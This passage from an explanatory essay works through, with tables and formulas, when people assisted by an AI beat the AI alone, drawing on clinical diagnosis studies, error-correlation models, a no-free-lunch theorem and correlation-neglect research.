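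The argument is sound only if people catch those errors. In the AI safety experiments by Shi and colleagues, people with AI tools recognised fewer unsafe plans than people without them. An agency that keeps a person in the process for this reason should test whether its staff stop rare and serious machine errors.

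## When a combination can beat both of its parts

Whether a person assisted by a machine does better than the machine alone depends on the cases where the two disagree. Suppose a person and a machine separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

Out of 100 cases, the machine alone gets 80 right and the person alone gets 70 right. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 90 right. Nobody could do better by choosing between them, because both give the same wrong answer in the other 10 cases.

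Now let the person see the machine's answers and make the final decision, keeping any answer on which the two agree. Let q be the share of the 20 cases where only the machine is right in which the person switches to its answer. Let r be the share of the 10 cases where only the person is right in which they keep their own. Then:

score = 60 + 20q + 10r

The person beats the machine only if the right overrides outnumber the wrong ones:

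10r > 20(1 − q)

If q is 0.8 and r is 0.5, the person makes five right overrides and four wrong ones and scores 81. This is synergy, because the machine alone scores 80. If q falls to 0.7 and r stays the same, the person makes six wrong overrides instead of four and scores 79. That is nine points more than the person would score alone, but one point less than the machine would.

A person who cannot tell which disagreements to override will always score lower than this machine. For example, someone who follows the machine in a random 70% of disagreements has a q of 0.7 and an r of 0.3, and scores 77.

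More generally, let x be the number of cases where only the machine is right and y the number where only the person is right. The person beats the machine if:

r / (1 − q) > x / y

The left side is how many times more likely the person is to override a wrong answer than a right one. In the example, it must be more than 2.

So the person has to know or notice something that the machine misses, and the two have to make different errors, or y would be zero. There must also be a way, through someone's judgement or a rule, to identify which is right when they disagree. A judge who has excellent private information in some cases can still do worse than the tool if she overrides it just as often in cases where she has none.

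### The same count in seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove this condition. If the machine is more accurate than the people and they never change an answer they share with it, synergy occurs exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. They also counted what happened in seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The table shows four of these studies, with q and r calculated from the counts.

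| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | q | r | Right answers kept against the AI | Wrong answers kept against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.91 | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.41 | 0.86 | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 45 | 9 |
| Bowel endoscopy videos | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.64 | 954 | 251 |

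In three of the seven studies, including the last two in the table, clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. In the other four, the AI did better than the clinicians alone, and most of the clinicians' overrides were wrong.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people rely on a strong AI too much to correct its mistakes. In their counts, however, underreliance reduced accuracy far more than automation bias did. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but adopted its right answers only 16% to 41% of the time. All four studies used a simulated AI, and clinicians might respond differently to a tool they know.

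In practice, people also sometimes change their answer even when the machine agrees with it. In the spinal X-ray study, they changed 16 right answers to wrong ones this way, and 10 wrong answers to right ones. The net loss of six right answers was small compared with the gain from correctly overriding the machine.

### Why a better machine is harder to beat

Suppose an update halves the machine's errors in the first example. The machine is now right in five of the 10 cases that only the person had right, and in five of the 10 that both had wrong.

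| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 65 | 5 |
| Person wrong | 25 | 5 |

The machine alone now scores 90. The person with a q of 0.8 and an r of 0.5 improves from 81 to 87.5, but goes from one point ahead of the machine to 2.5 points behind. The ratio x / y has risen from 2 to 5. Even if this person kept every right answer, making r equal to 1, they would only match the machine's score.

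In the pooled experiments, when the machine alone was better than the person alone, the combination usually did worse than the machine. One reason is that a better machine makes fewer errors for the person to catch and gives more right answers that the person might wrongly change.

### How much a second opinion adds

Two people who trained at the same hospital may make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from a colleague adds little. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much the mistakes of people and machines overlap. They asked 145 participants to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and gave the same pictures to five neural networks.

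Once the true answer was taken into account, the estimated correlation between judgements was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, and about 0.7 for two people or two machines. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated.

They also derived how good the best possible combination would be. In simplified notation, let s_H and s_M be the strength of the human's and the machine's signals, meaning how clearly the right answer stands out from the noise, and let ρ be the correlation. Then the strength S of the pair is given by:

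S² = (s_H² + s_M² − 2ρ × s_H × s_M) / (1 − ρ²)

The table applies this formula to a machine with a strength of 1.

| Partner | Partner's strength | Correlation | Strength of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second machine | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.08 |
| Person | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| Person | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.09 |
| Person | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.01 |

A person who is somewhat weaker than the machine can be as useful to it as a second machine, because their errors differ more. A person who is half as strong adds almost nothing. Steyvers and colleagues accordingly found that a mixed pair beat both two people and two machines only when the person and the machine were of similar accuracy. (This is not a test of synergy, because it compares pairs with other pairs.)

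The formula for combining answers was also more accurate when it included the person's and the machine's confidence. On the most distorted pictures, it was right 63.6% of the time using the answers alone. Adding the person's rating of low, medium or high confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the machine's confidence as well raised it to 72.2%.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when the correlation between the person's errors and the machine's is above a certain threshold, no rule based only on their two answers and their confidence can beat the better of the two. Their simple formula for that threshold holds only when both are close to guessing, so a hospital could not use it to decide whether to combine their answers.

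These results assume that somebody knows how good the machine is. A scientist who asks a new language model to forecast an experiment may not. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can be certain of gaining. They imagine someone who knows their own accuracy and can compare their forecasts with the machine's, but does not know exactly how closely the machine's forecasts follow the truth. For forecasts of a quantity, there is a way of using the machine that is guaranteed to help if and only if:

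γ < δ × n

Here γ is the highest possible covariance between the two parties' errors, δ is the lowest possible covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If the errors are unrelated or tend to cancel out, γ is zero or less, and any machine known to be somewhat informative will help. The person can benefit by working out which part of the machine's forecast could not have been predicted from their own, and moving their forecast a little in that direction. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the machine has to be better or the person worse before a gain is certain.

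Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and language models on questions about future events and social science, and found that their errors were correlated. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

### No free lunch

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule that genuinely uses both opinions can go wrong. This includes the seemingly reasonable rule of following whichever party is more confident, even if both are calibrated, so that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

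An invented example with 50 yes-or-no cases shows how.

| Cases | Truth | Person's probability of yes | Machine's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 67% | 22% |
| 5 | No | 67% | 0% |
| 35 | No | 0% | 22% |

The person and the machine are both calibrated. The person gives a 67% chance of yes to 15 cases, of which 10 are yes, and the machine gives a 22% chance to 45 cases, of which 10 are yes. The person gets 45 cases right and the machine gets 40. In the 10 cases in the top row, the machine is more confident, because 22% is further from 50% than 67% is, but the answer is yes. A rule that follows whichever of the two is more confident therefore gets those 10 cases wrong, and gets 40 right in total.

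With 50 more cases in which the person and the machine swap roles, each scores 85 out of 100, but the rule scores only 80. Averaging the two probabilities also scores 80.

Peng and colleagues show that any fixed rule for turning two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no can do worse than the less accurate party, unless it always follows the same party. The rule can safely switch to the other party only when that party is certain, at exactly 0% or 100%. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the 95% may no longer hold in the cases where the two disagree.

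This exception is a mathematical version of the broken-leg case. One party can make every decision except where the other steps in to correct an obvious error. People are often certain and wrong, so the guarantee holds only if their certainty is justified.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for all situations, but it does not show that combining usually fails. A rule for combining predictions can do well when the two parties' errors are known to be independent. Such a rule can also learn from past cases how the two behave together. In the example, the answer is yes every time one party gives 67% and the other 22%. A rule that had learned this would get all 100 cases right, although neither party can get more than 85 right alone.

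A person making the final decision can also look at the case itself, while a rule based on two probabilities uses only those numbers. Campagner and colleagues rely on this difference to argue that synergy is possible despite the theorem. But looking at the case helps only if it leads the person to make more right overrides than wrong ones.

### Advice that repeats what a person already knows

The radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI treated its reading as new evidence even when it partly repeated their own, a mistake called correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026), an MIT-led study, shows when this mistake outweighs the benefit of advice.

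In their model, the person and the machine each hold some pieces of evidence, all equally informative, and some of the pieces are the same. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared pieces twice. The accuracy of the decision then depends on:

effective evidence = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose the person has 10 pieces of evidence and the machine has five, four of which the person already has. The four shared pieces get a weight of 2, and the other seven get a weight of 1. The effective evidence is 15² / 23, or about 9.8 pieces. That is less than the 10 the person started with, so the advice left the person slightly worse off even though it included a new piece. Without double counting, the person would have had 11.

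The table gives more examples, each with a person who starts with 10 pieces. In the last column, the person gives the machine only half the weight they should.

| Machine's pieces | Already known to the person | Effective evidence, full weight | Effective evidence, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| 15 | 9 | 14.5 | 13.5 |

The gain over the better of the two is largest in the third row, where the machine is as good as the person and has mostly different evidence. In the last row, advice at full weight raises the person's evidence slightly more, to 14.5 pieces, but the machine alone has 15 and does better than the person using its advice.

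Giving the machine's prediction half weight turns the loss in the first row into a small gain, because it reduces the double counting. So when a weak machine mostly repeats what people already know, teaching them to trust it fully could make their decisions worse. With a stronger machine, half weight makes too little use of good evidence.

Kong and colleagues give an exact threshold. Let λ be the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has, and β the weight the person gives the machine, where 1 is full weight. A person who ignores the overlap does worse with the machine than without it if:

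machine's evidence / person's evidence < (β + 2λ − 2) / β

At full weight, harm is possible only if the person already has more than half of the machine's evidence. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a copy of MIT's press release, states that with high overlap and strong neglect the team will do worse than either would alone. This overstates the theorem, under which the assisted person can do worse than the person alone or worse than the machine alone, but never worse than both.

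In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the same group concludes that if machines keep improving and people do not get better at using them, the machine alone will eventually do best. As the machine gains most of what the person knows, the person adds less but still counts the shared evidence twice. A more capable machine does not necessarily overlap less with the person. If it improves by drawing at random on the same pool of evidence, the share of its evidence that the person already has stays the same on average. Kong and colleagues therefore suggest training machines to supply what people lack.

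The data used to test the model came from 315 online workers, who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing a language model's response. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Workers who saw GPT-4o's responses reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88%. Workers who saw responses from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 80%, about the same as the 79% it scored alone.

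The workers gave the models' answers only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled disagreements using the worker's confidence and the model's usual accuracy on each question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the model in 92% of disagreements, while the workers did so in 70%, and it raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With the smaller model, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad.

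This is good evidence of underreliance but weak evidence on whether overlap does harm, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller model, far below the level at which the theory predicts any harm. The chest X-ray results are better evidence that double counting matters.

### Four ways to combine

Organisations can settle disagreements between a person and a machine in several ways, and each requires different knowledge about the two.

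| Method | What settles a disagreement | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The person's judgement of each case | When the machine tends to be wrong, and how much of its evidence the person already has |
| Averaging by formula | Weights learned from past cases | Both parties' separate answers and confidence on cases where the truth is known |
| Delegation | The type of case | Which party is more accurate on each type, using types that someone can recognise in advance |
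| Second reading | A set rule or a third reader | How often each party misses a condition or gives a false alarm, how often they err together, and how common the condition is |

Giving a person the machine's prediction as advice takes the least preparation, but it is the most demanding method for the person, who has to estimate all of this while deciding. It is also the best way to use a fact that no one could have anticipated.

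A formula can combine the human and machine judgements so that the person doesn't have to. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Neuroscientists and language models had to say which of two versions of a research summary gave the study's real result. The formula multiplied each answer by the confidence behind it and by a weight learned from other cases, then added the results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human improved every team of models. When the formula ignored confidence, adding a human no longer reliably helped.

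Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only a little better than the experts, because people can add little to the predictions of a far better model. The models were versions of Llama 2, which is now very old. The result shows that experts can improve a combination even when they are less accurate than the model, but it doesn't show that they would still improve on the best models of late 2026.

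Averaging can help more when the answer is a number. If a person values a $200,000 house at $180,000 and a machine values it at $230,000, their average of $205,000 is closer than either estimate. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that choosing between two answers can never beat the perfect chooser, who scored 90 in the first example. A combination of numerical estimates can beat the perfect chooser.

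Delegation can beat both parties only if each is better at some recognisable type of case. Suppose the 100 cases from the first example include 70 routine ones and 30 unusual ones. The machine gets 60 of the routine cases right and the person 45. On the unusual cases, the machine gets 20 right and the person 25. Giving the routine cases to the machine and the unusual ones to the person gets 85 right. If the machine were better at both types, it would be best to give it every case. Ferrario describes a 2022 proof by Donahue and colleagues that the combination cannot beat both parties when one is at least as good as the other on every type of case, provided that the combination's error on each type lies between the two parties' own.

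In a second reading, neither party should see the other's answer before giving its own. Suppose each detects a disease in 80% of people who have it and correctly clears 90% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. A clinic could require both to find the disease before diagnosing it, or diagnose it whenever either does.

| Share of people with the disease | One reader | Both must find it | Either is enough |
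|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.0% correct | 95.5% correct | 82.5% correct |
| 70% | 83.0% correct | 74.5% correct | 91.5% correct |

The right rule for combining two readers' findings does better than either reader alone, without anyone judging who is right in a particular case, but the wrong rule does worse than a single reader. The gain shrinks if the readers often err on the same cases. The most accurate rule may also not be the best one. In this example, requiring both readers to find a rare cancer gives the most correct answers but catches only 64% of the cancers, while accepting either reader's finding catches 96%. A screening programme might reasonably accept more false alarms to catch more cancers, or pay a third reader to settle disagreements.

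### When circumstances change

A common objection to all these calculations is that they use past cases, while people are most valuable when the future differs from the past. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a disease may appear that was not in the machine's training data. Ferrario and colleagues accept that measures of synergy summarise past performance and do not show whether it will continue if the cases, the machine or its users change.

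The objection is partly right. In the earlier example, the assisted person scored 79 and the machine scored 80. Suppose conditions change so that the machine and the unassisted person are both right in 50 cases, only the machine in 10, only the person in 20 and neither in 20. The machine's score then falls to 60, but if q and r stay at 0.7 and 0.5, the assisted person's score falls only to 67.

Keeping the person therefore lowers accuracy by one point in ordinary conditions and raises it by seven in changed ones. This improves overall accuracy if more than one case in eight arises under changed conditions. If errors in those cases are especially harmful, keeping the person could be worthwhile even when such cases are much rarer.

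But this assumes that the person still notices the machine's errors. If years of accurate advice have made them less watchful and r has fallen to 0.2, the combination scores 76 in ordinary conditions, four points below the machine alone, and 61 in changed ones, one point above it. Adding the person then raises the average score only if changed conditions account for more than four-fifths of cases. People also learn from past cases, so they may do no better than the machine with a disease they have never seen.

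The evidence on whether people catch a machine's errors is mixed. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County often corrected for scores that were too low, but students in the flight simulator often missed events that their aid failed to flag.

An organisation that keeps people for this reason can test them and the machine together on cases from another hospital or a later year, and on planted errors. It can also have staff decide a random sample of cases without the machine, to check whether their own judgement has declined.
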